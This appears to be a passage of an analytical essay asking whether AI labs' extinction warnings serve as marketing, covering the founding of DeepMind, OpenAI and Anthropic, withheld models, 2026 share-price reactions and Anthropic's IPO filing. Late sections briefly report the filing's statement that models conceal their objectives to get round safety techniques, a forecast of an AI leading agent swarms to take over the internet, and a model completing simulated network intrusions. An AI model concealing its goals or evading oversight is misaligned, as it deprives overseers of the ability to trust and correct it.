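Elon Musk's investment in DeepMind fits the marketing claim better, because a warning about extinction helped to bring it in, whether or not Hassabis meant it to. Over lunch at SpaceX, Musk told Hassabis that he wanted to colonise Mars to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work only if superintelligent machines did not follow people there and destroy them. Musk hadn't thought of that, and he soon invested to stay close to the technology.

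Legg, at least, appears to have been sincere. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* revisits an interview he gave to LessWrong in 2011. He put the chance that badly made AI would cause human extinction within a year or so of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said nobody had a good estimate. He doubted that researchers could make AI safe before they knew how it would work, which he called a chicken-and-egg problem. He also worried that large companies and governments might panic and start an arms race once they took the danger seriously. He kept raising the subject with job applicants. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told TIME that talking to him had made her worry about her children's future.

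DeepMind's founders also gave up money for safety. In 2012 Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu bid against one another to hire Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. Hassabis concluded that DeepMind could not stay independent against such rivals. Facebook offered the founders a bigger personal payout than Google did, but it would not accept their demands for a ban on military use and an independent board to oversee any AGI. They sold to Google for $650 million. The conditions achieved less than the founders had hoped. Mallaby acknowledges that Hassabis has not fully kept the promise on military use. The ethics board first met in a room beside Musk's office, and four months later Musk launched a competitor.

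### What OpenAI's founders wrote to one another

Sam Altman was running Y Combinator, which invests in very young start-ups, when he wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The people he thanked for reading drafts of that post and its sequel included Dario Amodei, Luke Muehlhauser of Yudkowsky's institute, and Holden Karnofsky, who led what became the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

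Three months later, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to be developed anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, with a non-profit holding the technology on behalf of the world. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit, and a LessWrong user collected it with many others in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

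The founders expressed fear of AI even in these emails to one another, where they would probably have dropped a pretence. Altman told Musk that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In a private strategy memo of January 2018, Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." The emails are imperfect evidence, though, because lawyers and OpenAI chose which ones to publish, and one reader of the collection suspects that executives discuss power by phone instead. Altman also wanted Musk's money and knew that Musk feared AI. In his 2024 complaint, Musk accused Altman of preying on that fear.

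Musk was most afraid of Google. Metz and colleagues describe a party in July 2015 at which Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. Musk testified at the trial in 2026 that he had once asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out humanity, and that Page had said this would be fine as long as the AI survived (Invezz, *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed*, 2026). The quarrel at the party cannot have been the sole origin of OpenAI, because Altman had proposed the laboratory weeks earlier. In private, Musk wrote more about who would win than about extinction. He complained in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

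The founders were less candid about money. In November 2015 Musk told Brockman that $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not give. OpenAI then announced $1 billion. Musk gave about $38 million, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). OpenAI says other donors gave more than $90 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024).

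OpenAI told the public that it would share its research because this was best for the world, but it also had a private reason, which was recruitment. In January 2016 somebody wrote to Musk that giving AI away might make the world more dangerous, and sent him an essay from the rationalist blog Slate Star Codex. Ilya Sutskever, a founder who became OpenAI's chief scientist, agreed that the company should share less as it got closer to AGI, but added that sharing everything was right for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Two months later Brockman drafted an answer for *Wired* which admitted that OpenAI might one day withhold dangerous research but did not mention recruitment.

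The mission helped OpenAI hire people cheaply. Its founding researchers earned $275,000 a year and a small share in Y Combinator's start-ups, while Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year. When DeepMind prepared counter-offers, Altman told Musk that the staff were unmoved because DeepMind did not have "'do the right thing' on their side". In a 2018 memo, Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". Musk thought the whole point of OpenAI's announcement was to attract talent, but the opening he and Altman drafted for it did not mention extinction. In it, they promised to benefit humanity without having to make a profit.

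### The quarrel over control and the 2026 trial

By 2017 the founders doubted that a charity could afford to build AGI. Sutskever estimated that Google's main AI group had about 100,000 of the chips used to train neural networks, while OpenAI had 600. According to OpenAI's timeline, it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars.

When the founders negotiated over a for-profit company, Musk wanted most of the shares and control at the start. In September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him and Altman that they had founded OpenAI partly "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" and should not create a structure that would let Musk become a dictator. They asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and admitted that hopes of financial return had been driving their own decisions. Musk replied that he had had enough, and he left the board in February 2018.

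Brockman was more candid in his journal, quoted in *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026). That September he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November he and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would remain a non-profit. Afterwards Brockman wrote that if they turned it into a company three months later, "then it was a lie". OpenAI replied in *The truth Elon left out* that Musk had quoted the journal out of context. It said Musk had also agreed to a for-profit structure in 2017, and that the talks ended because he demanded full control. Musk may well have agreed to a for-profit company, but that doesn't make the November assurance honest.

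Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in Oakland in April 2026. The jury took two hours to decide that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jurors did not rule on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026), so the verdict is not evidence about anyone's motives.

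Altman testified that when the founders asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI if he died, Musk suggested passing it to his children. An OpenAI employee testified that Musk called him a "jackass" when he challenged Musk over AI safety, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Brockman testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, and Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer pressed him to give back $29 billion.

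In Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, asked whether anybody still believed that love of humanity was driving any of this, and answered, "It's power." Much of the record supports him. The emails and the journal contradict what the founders promised about money and the non-profit, but they do not contradict the warnings. Brockman wanted a billion dollars, and he also wrote in private that everyone might die.

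Altman's warnings softened later. Garrison Lovely points out in The Obsolete Newsletter that in June 2015 Altman said publicly that AI would most likely end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". By November 2023 he was saying that he didn't think we would all go extinct. He may have changed his mind because chatbots turned out to be fairly obedient, or because investors and regulators were now listening. The second explanation makes him look cynical, but it fits poorly with the hype version of the marketing claim, since it implies that talk of extinction had become bad for business. An employee of one of the leading companies told Lovely that he had discussed the danger privately with nearly everyone relevant, and that their concern was usually genuine.

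### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years in March 2017. It expected more benefit from the partnership than from the money, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its advisers, Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

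The grant was between a fifth and a quarter of what OpenAI raised as a charity. It arrived more than a year after OpenAI launched, so it helped the lab grow but did not help start it.

Open Philanthropy's $30 million gave it a say in OpenAI but not control. Karnofsky tried to keep OpenAI a non-profit. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, who advised OpenAI and worked with Musk, passed on Altman's account that the move towards profit had "irked" Karnofsky. By that account, Karnofsky had possibly offered a more substantial sum if OpenAI stayed as it was, and Altman mentioned $100 million. Nothing firm came of it. In 2019, while Karnofsky was on the board, OpenAI created a company that capped its investors' returns, and Microsoft put in $1 billion. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined later that year. She was one of the directors who dismissed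 Altman in November 2023, but employees and investors forced the board to take him back within five days.

### Anthropic and the FTX stake

The movement played its largest part at Anthropic. Amodei, who had ties to effective altruism, led OpenAI's work on the language model GPT-3. Metz and colleagues report that he thought the Microsoft deal was making OpenAI too commercial, that he and others asked the board to remove Altman, and that they left when this failed. Amodei has denied that he left because of Microsoft. In a 2024 podcast interview, he said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive and that it is better to pursue your own with people you trust. About fifteen people started Anthropic in 2021.

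Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round that May, which raised $124 million. Moskovitz also invested, as did Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who was not an effective altruist. Sam Bankman-Fried led the second round, which raised $580 million in April 2022. His cryptocurrency businesses, the exchange FTX and the trading firm Alameda, invested about $500 million for roughly 8% of the company. So about 70% of the money in the first two rounds came from one effective altruist's businesses, and much of the rest came from people who shared his concern about AI.

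FTX collapsed seven months later, and prosecutors said that Bankman-Fried had used customers' deposits to buy such investments. In 2024 FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold the Anthropic stake for about $1.3 billion, much of it to an Abu Dhabi investment fund. The proceeds went to FTX's creditors, not to AI safety. By then Amazon had agreed to invest $4 billion in Anthropic, and Google had agreed to invest $2 billion.

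### The argument for building

Altman's email of May 2015 contains the start of an argument that all three groups of founders used in some form. Written out in full, it has four steps:

1. Somebody will build AGI, whatever we do.
2. How it turns out depends on who builds it.
3. We would be more careful than the people who would otherwise be in front.
4. Our joining in will not speed up the race so much that it cancels the benefit of our care.

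Suleyman defended DeepMind on these lines, telling Metz and colleagues that the goal was to reduce the harms of AI, not to pause its development. OpenAI added in its 2018 charter that advocacy alone "would be insufficient" and that a laboratory needs to be at the cutting edge to influence what AI does to society. As Legg pointed out, researchers also need powerful systems to study in order to learn how such systems go wrong. OpenAI tried to address the danger of a race as well, promising in the charter to stop competing with any careful project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead.

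Step 3 is easy to believe about oneself, and each founder who acted on the argument gave the next one another rival to worry about. DeepMind's founders thought they were uniquely placed to protect the world because they understood the risks. Musk and Altman started OpenAI because they did not trust DeepMind. Amodei started Anthropic because he did not trust the direction of OpenAI, and Musk started xAI in 2023 for much the same reason.

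Some insiders saw the problem with step 4. In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, warned Musk that a laboratory that publishes its work but cannot compete with Google "might in fact be making things worse", because Google could copy any advance almost at once and run it on far more computers.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reckless leader would bring a 20% chance of catastrophe and a careful one 10%. If a careful newcomer has a one-in-four chance of getting there first, its entry lowers the overall risk to 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 20%, or 17.5%. But if the extra competition leaves everybody less time for safety and adds three percentage points whoever wins, the risk becomes 20.5%, slightly higher than if the newcomer had stayed out. If the competition adds only one point, the risk is 18.5%, and the newcomer's entry still reduces it.

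Nobody can measure that harm directly. A founder who is sure of step 1 will think it is small, believing the race would have happened anyway. But the people who said in 2015 that nobody could stop AGI barely tried to stop it, when few laboratories were aiming for it. If enough capable people reason this way, their belief makes step 1 true.

### How much later would others have built it?

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money when hardly anybody took AGI seriously, and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

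Yudkowsky regards the founding of OpenAI as a disaster. In 2021 he wrote that nothing else Musk did could make up for it, because it destroyed a budding spirit of cooperation and shifted the question to who would own the technology. In a *Time* article in March 2023, the month after Altman's remark, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to training large models.

Altman was partly teasing a critic, so "more than anyone" needn't be taken literally, but the introduction to Thiel did happen. The emails contain less evidence that Yudkowsky influenced OpenAI directly. His influence there probably came through Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and people like Amodei.

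There is evidence that others would have built similar systems anyway. In the 2012 auction for Hinton and two others who could train neural networks, Google, Microsoft and Baidu bid tens of millions of dollars because the networks worked. Nvidia already made the chips, which it had developed for video games. Google had its own AI group apart from DeepMind, and in 2017 its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Google submitted 83 papers to a leading AI conference for 2018, while the universities with the most submissions had between 20 and 30 each. At the end of 2018, Musk told his co-founders that OpenAI's chance of mattering beside Google was 0%, "not 1%".

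He was wrong, which counts against the idea that OpenAI made no difference. OpenAI committed earlier and more heavily than Google to making language models bigger. DeepMind underestimated this approach around 2019 and temporarily fell behind, according to the review of Mallaby's book. Google was also more cautious about releasing its models. Hassabis told Mallaby that the public was much more tolerant of chatbots that make things up than Google had assumed.

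Announcement dates for large language models give a rough idea of how far ahead OpenAI was. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training. The Chinese company Huawei published a model of similar size eleven months later. Microsoft and Nvidia announced a larger one after seventeen months, DeepMind after nineteen, and Meta released a close copy after two years. All of them could see that OpenAI's approach had worked, so they would probably have taken longer without OpenAI, and a year looks like the minimum delay.

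There is no good way to set a maximum, but three or four years seems plausible, because chips were getting better and cheaper and somebody would have been tempted to try a bigger experiment. It could be less if a researcher at Google had won the argument for scale in 2019. China's laboratories are weaker evidence than they look, since they have learned much from what American companies published. Google has since caught up. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) recounts how Google's Gemini model pushed OpenAI into a "code red", with the help of a parent company that can pay for the computers out of its profits.

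Speeding up AI by even a few years would matter a great deal to someone who thinks safety research needs time. For people who worry about AI's present harms, it would mean that the industry they object to arrived somewhat earlier, with different companies in it.

### Founding a company and advertising it

People in the AI safety movement helped to start these companies. Their role was small at DeepMind, larger at OpenAI and decisive at Anthropic, where they supplied most of the early money. Critics sometimes treat this history as proof that AI safety was marketing all along, but advertisers try to persuade other people to buy, while Tallinn and Moskovitz were spending their own money on something they feared. Others in or near the movement resisted the companies' plans. Karnofsky opposed the turn to profit, and Musk's correspondent opposed the openness that was helping OpenAI to recruit.

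Fear of AI attracted some money and talent. It brought Musk to DeepMind and gave OpenAI's researchers a reason to turn down better pay. Warnings about AI therefore had the effect of promoting it, but among a small number of people who already moved in the same circles. The larger sums came from companies that wanted a working product. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, told Altman and Brockman that he would stay sceptical of large language models until one could pass an advanced biology exam. In August 2022 they took GPT-4 to his house, with Microsoft's chief executive present, and it got 59 of the 60 questions right.

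## Do warnings of extinction help companies sell AI?

Fear of AI brought DeepMind and OpenAI some early money and talent, mostly from people who already took the danger seriously. Under the much broader hype version of the marketing claim, public warnings also help sell AI to people who have never thought about superintelligence, such as an office manager choosing software or someone choosing shares for a pension fund.

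### Why danger might sell

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in Undark in 2023 that "doomsaying is great marketing." He reasoned that people who believe AI could end human existence will also believe that it matters, and that anyone who has not yet brought it into a business or classroom will fear being left behind. Calo thinks most signatories of the 2023 extinction statement were sincerely worried, so his argument is mainly about the effect of the warnings. Michael Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, makes the same inference in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. He writes that a technology that can wipe out civilisation can surely deal with some work emails.

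The argument that these warnings help sell AI is weaker than it sounds when applied to customers. An office manager wants software that does what she asks, and an AI that escapes human control wouldn't. Hearing that AI will soon be able to do almost anything gives her a reason to start learning how to use it, but she has reason to wait if the company says its AI may deceive the people who run it. The fear of being left behind probably works best on buyers who can't judge the product for themselves. Buyers who can are harder to impress. Bill Gates, for example, wanted to see a model pass a biology exam.

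Investors have more reason to respond to a warning because they are paying for what a company may become. To use invented numbers, suppose they give a company a 20% chance of building something worth $5 trillion and think it will otherwise be worth nothing. They will value it at $1 trillion. If a frightening announcement persuades them that the chance is 25%, the value rises to $1.25 trillion. But suppose the announcement also makes them consider, for the first time, that governments might impose restrictions, which they think would halve the company's value. The announcement still raises the company's valuation if they put the chance of restrictions below 40%.

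The hype version makes sense as a business strategy only if investors learn something from the announcement. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that an action is good evidence of a hidden quality if it is harder for people who lack that quality. A bare warning fails this test because any company can easily issue one. Refusing to release a product also fails, because a company with a superb model gives up a lot of revenue by withholding it, while a company with a mediocre model gives up very little. Unless outsiders can test the model, investors learn almost nothing from a refusal to release it.

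Danger can make a job seem important to recruits, and it gives conscientious people a reason to want to do the job themselves. It can also drive them away, as it did Jacob Coxon. Press coverage is the easiest benefit to believe in, since a story about the end of the world gets a company front-page attention that it would otherwise have to pay for.

Front-page warnings of extinction also reach legislators and people who live near proposed data centres. A company that has publicly said its product might kill people would struggle to convince a court that it could not have foreseen the harm. A warning should raise a company's value if it gives investors new, checkable evidence of what the product can do and nobody expects the government to respond. It should lower the company's value if investors already knew what the product could do and learn only that regulation, lawsuits or public hostility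 have become more likely.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on about eight million web pages. GPT-2 could continue a news story from its opening, writing several paragraphs that often made sense. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It said people might use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse. It also called the decision an experiment, since laboratories might one day have to withhold something more dangerous.

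None of these reasons involved extinction. But OpenAI had shown the model to reporters in advance, and some of them turned a worry about spam into a story about an AI too dangerous to release. One British newspaper wrote that the company had to keep the model locked up for the good of humanity. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear while making it harder for other scientists to check its work.

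OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then, two recent computer science graduates from Brown University had built their own version with about $50,000 of computing. Anandkumar's complaint looks fair in hindsight, at least about the coverage, because GPT-2 wasn't very dangerous and the delay mostly gave OpenAI practice and publicity.

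Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July, five months after the headlines, but an email released in the American government's antitrust case against Google suggests that the motive was worry about Google's engineering rather than the news coverage. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to Gates and to Satya Nadella, the chief executive. Scott said he had been dismissive when AI laboratories were competing to win games, but began to take them seriously once they built language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. He became "very, very worried" when he looked into how far Microsoft had fallen behind Google. The published text leaves out much of the email, so other motives are possible.

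OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 is good evidence that a warning can win a company attention. It is almost no help in judging whether warnings win customers, because OpenAI had no commercial product until June 2020.

### Anthropic restricts Mythos

Dario Amodei worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI. Seven years later his own company, Anthropic, withheld a model on much stronger evidence. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not put the model on general sale because it was too good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Instead it gave access to about fifty organisations that make or maintain important software, so that they could repair the flaws before attackers had similar models. Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security.

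Outsiders could check some of this. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos on a simulated attack that takes 32 steps, from first entering a company's network to controlling all of it. Mythos finished the attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had finished it. Nobody was defending the simulated network, though, so the test could not show whether Mythos would get into a well-protected company. The security firm AISLE found that small, cheap models could recognise some of the flaws Mythos had found when shown the relevant code. Recognising a flaw this way is much easier than searching a whole operating system for one, but the result suggests that Mythos was less of a leap than the headlines implied.

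Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, comparing the company to someone who says he has built a bomb and then offers to sell you a shelter. The comparison identifies a version of the mechanism that Calo and Serazio leave out, in which a company sells protection from the danger as well as the powerful technology that creates it. But within weeks OpenAI had restricted one of its own cybersecurity models to approved users, either as the same kind of marketing or because it had found the same problem.

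In an essay that June, Amodei wrote that Mythos proved AI models were now "tools of global and national strategic consequence", and asked governments to prepare for biological risks and for AI that acts on its own. A reader could equally take the quoted claim as a warning or as an advertisement.

Anthropic's revenue was $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and it expected $10.9 billion in the second, when it announced Mythos. Revenue was already growing quickly before the announcement, so the increase is weak evidence that fear-based marketing worked. By early April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, its annualised revenue had already passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Much of the growth came from businesses and developers who used Claude to write and review code, and programmers can see for themselves whether code works. These customers also couldn't buy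 Mythos, and Anthropic offered organisations with access up to $100 million worth of free use. The announcement may still have improved the reputation of Anthropic's other models, but the revenue figures can't show whether it did.

The Mythos announcement is the best case so far for the hype version because it gave investors evidence that someone else could test, which a bare warning does not. But if a company says its model can break into computers and the model then does so, the accusation becomes that the company is advertising a real ability. "Criti-hype" would be the wrong word for that, since nobody has exaggerated very much.

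### The market on 14 September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for a deliberate, worldwide slowdown in AI development. He wrote that "building too fast is reckless", and warned that within six to twelve months an AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. Altman and Elon Musk supported him. In an earlier report, quoted in an article by the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic had already said that slowing the technology down, if anyone could do it effectively, "would likely be a good thing".

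Most AI companies' shares fell when the markets opened on Monday, although they should have risen if warnings make the companies more valuable. Eva Roytburg (2026) described that morning's trading in New York in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*. Among chipmakers, Nvidia was down more than 3%, and Intel, AMD and Marvell were down between 5% and 6%. An index of semiconductor companies had lost almost 6%. Amazon was down about 1.6%, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta roughly 1.4%.

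Some of those morning prices changed before the close. Nvidia finished 3.4% lower, as Stan Choe (2026) of the Associated Press reported in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index had been down 1.3% but ended 0.6% lower. AMD closed down 4% and the memory-chip maker Micron about 5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). In Tokyo, SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, lost 10.7% according to Choe and 13% according to The News International.

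Closing figures by sector suggest that Alphabet and Meta kept their gains. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reports that technology companies fell 1.67% and communication services, which includes both firms, rose 2.79%. Microsoft is in the technology sector, so these figures don't show how its shares closed.

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, gave Roytburg an explanation for the split. Nvidia earns its money when other companies build data centres. If AI improves more slowly, Microsoft, Amazon and Google can stop building and collect the profits from what they already have. Amazon did something similar after the pandemic, when it built fewer warehouses and its cash flow surged. Dan Ives, another analyst, thought that Meta and the software companies would use a pause at OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up.

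Other things happened that day, most of them bad for shares. Oil approached $110 a barrel in the morning because of the fighting in the Middle East, and closed at $105.68. The interest rate on ten-year American government debt reached 5% for the first time in nearly three years. Traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise its own rate that Wednesday. Investors had also been worrying for some time that AI shares were too expensive. Over the weekend, Altman had said that OpenAI would probably not sell shares to the public until the following year, which meant a longer wait for early investors such as SoftBank.

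Oil and interest rates can explain why the market fell, but they don't explain well why chipmakers fell while Alphabet rose, or why the software companies did so well. Autodesk gained 7.8%, Intuit 5.5% and Adobe 5.3%. All three had fallen earlier because investors feared that AI would undercut their businesses. A trader who believed that AI was about to become powerful enough to seize the internet would have had little reason to buy their shares. Traders seem to have paid attention to the request to slow down and expected AI to be less disruptive as a result, at least for a while.

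This counts against the simple claim that talk of catastrophe pushes up the price of AI shares. It is not a clean test of the hype version, because Amodei combined a warning with a proposal to build less, and their effects on share prices can't be separated. Anthropic and OpenAI also weren't publicly traded that day. Alphabet and Amazon both own part of Anthropic, and that morning one company's shares rose while the other's fell.

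The call for a slowdown may also have hurt Anthropic less than it appears. Luria doubted that the slowdown was real, since no company had stopped training models. "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down," he told Roytburg. A slowdown that applied to everyone would keep the leading companies ahead. Some chatbot subscribers have since sued, alleging that the slowdown is an illegal agreement between competitors. Still, an executive who wanted only to raise the price of AI shares would have been foolish to ask for fewer chips.

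### Anthropic sells its shares

Amodei wrote his essay while Anthropic was preparing to go public. The company had submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus to the American regulator on 1 June, more than three months earlier. A chief executive who is about to sell shares has a strong motive to make his product sound powerful, but he also has the most to lose by upsetting the market.

The prospectus came out on 26 October. It is a better test than an essay or an interview because it is written for investors, who can sue if it misleads them. Beatrice Nolan (2026) quotes its most striking passages in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside the company shared this concern. It said its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques,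 including by concealing their objectives. It also said the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe.

The list of risks in Anthropic's IPO filing filled 93 of 335 pages, while SpaceX's list filled 38, as Barbara Ortutay (2026) reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. A chart in Madison Mills's *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026) puts Anthropic's list at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600. The list from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and has never warned that they could cause extinction, ran to 50,400 words, so some of the length must come from legal caution.

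A company lists these risks to explain why its shares might lose value, and to protect itself if they do, so it would be odd to call that part of the document a sales pitch. The founders' letter to investors is closer to one. In it, they write that they founded Anthropic largely "to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers", which makes the danger a problem that the company exists to solve.

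Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely and is very worried about it, read the filing line by line. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, and tries to sound as much as possible like a normal company. He also notes that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. If talk of extinction were good for the share price, Anthropic should have emphasized it in this filing, but in his reading it did the opposite.

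Part of his reading also supports the critics. He thinks self-improving AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic had described the same prospect with alarm in the report that prompted Newport's attack on "doom trolling". Investors can connect the danger with the business plan even if the company doesn't mention extinction to them, because the ability to design its own successor would make a machine both frightening and valuable.

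Anthropic's caution has also cost it business. In February 2026 it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a risk to national security. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decide, and that customers might delay buying or demand extra protection. The dispute had little to do with extinction, but it shows that a reputation for caution can put off a very large customer.

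Investors bought the shares anyway, at $83 each, which was above the range Anthropic had proposed, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, whereas private investors had valued it at a little under $1 trillion in late May. The sale initially raised $81.3 billion, against $75 billion for SpaceX in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), though Inquisitr adds that SpaceX's total later reached $85.7 billion. On the first day of trading, 19 November, the shares closed at just over $97, up 17%, while American share indexes were at their lowest for seven months, according to Alina Maria Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). The following Tuesday they dropped below $83, during a fall in AI shares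 described in Associated Press' *Nvidia and other AI stocks fall* (2026).

Anthropic's value rose by about half within six months after its chief executive had asked the world to slow down. That rules out the idea that such warnings ruin a company, but it isn't evidence that they helped. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, three and a half times its first-quarter revenue. Investors may have been excited by the warnings, ignored them, or valued the shares less because of them but still paid more because of the revenue.

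On the same Saturday that Amodei's essay appeared, Altman announced that OpenAI would probably wait until 2027. No shares had fallen yet, so the market's reaction cannot have caused the delay.

### Advertisements and executives

A company's paid advertising is a good guide to what it thinks will persuade customers. Serazio studied more than seventy recent television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. In the ones he describes, AI organises a book club, writes a child's fan letter and helps with a eulogy. He argues that companies have to make an artificial and rather unpopular product feel like an authentic part of people's lives.

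He doesn't think this contradicts his view that doom is part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". The commercials make AI seem friendly, and the warnings make it seem powerful enough to be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. That could be true if the two messages reach different people, but then the hype argument explains much less about how companies sell AI to ordinary customers. Newport asks AI companies to behave like normal consumer businesses and explain what their products are good for, which they already do in their paid commercials.

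The heads of the largest technology companies mostly avoid the subject of extinction or dismiss it. In late 2024 Garrison Lovely, the journalist who wrote about Altman's change of tone, collected what they had said. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, and all nine had beaten the American stock market in the two years since ChatGPT came out. Their leaders therefore had a strong reason to repeat warnings of extinction if those warnings were good for business.

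Musk was the only current head of such a company who said plainly that AI might end humanity. Nadella was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI as capable as people. Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought the idea of an AI overlord was "overhyped", and his successor as chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote to shareholders about AI's benefits without mentioning extinction. Tim Cook of Apple avoided the question on television. Sundar Pichai of Google came closest to agreeing with Musk when he said the downside was "at some point, that humanity loses control" of the technology.

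Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Nvidia's value had grown from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in those two years, and no company had gained more from the belief that AI is powerful. Huang had encouraged that belief without warning of extinction.

In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg said that fears of an AI takeover were more hysterical than valid. Two years earlier, according to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he had invited Musk to a meeting to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Metz writes that Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm. He expected talk of extinction to bring regulation, so he wanted less of that talk. This evidence is unusually useful because it concerns what an executive wanted in private.

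Amodei seemed to be moving in the same direction in October 2024, when he published a 14,000-word essay about how good the future could be. He wrote it partly because he had a reputation as a "doomer". Lovely suspected that investors, lawyers and the fear of regulation were pushing the founders of AI companies to be more optimistic, though he acknowledged that their opinions might have changed.

By September 2026 that trend had reversed. Amodei was asking for a slowdown, and Altman, who had sounded more relaxed for several years, told *Fortune* it was "absolutely" possible that AI would escape human control. Musk agreed, as he had for more than a decade. Huang still sounded optimistic.

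A defender of the hype version could reply that only some companies benefit from fear. OpenAI and Anthropic need investors to believe in a machine that does not exist yet, while Nvidia already sells as many chips as it can make and Meta has another business to protect. That would fit the pattern Lovely found, but so would the simpler explanation that OpenAI and Anthropic were founded by people who had worried about superintelligence for years.

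### What an experiment could show

Experiments can isolate the effect of a warning, which share prices and speeches can't do because too many other things happen at the same time. Researchers have run such experiments with other dangerous products. In one that Yael Steinhart, Ziv Carmon and Yaacov Trope published in 2013, smokers saw an advertisement for an unfamiliar brand of cigarettes, with or without a health warning. Smokers who saw the warning bought fewer cigarettes than those who didn't if they expected to get them the next day, but more if they expected to wait three months. The researchers concluded that, as the purchase becomes more distant, people think less about the danger and more about how honest the advertiser seems.

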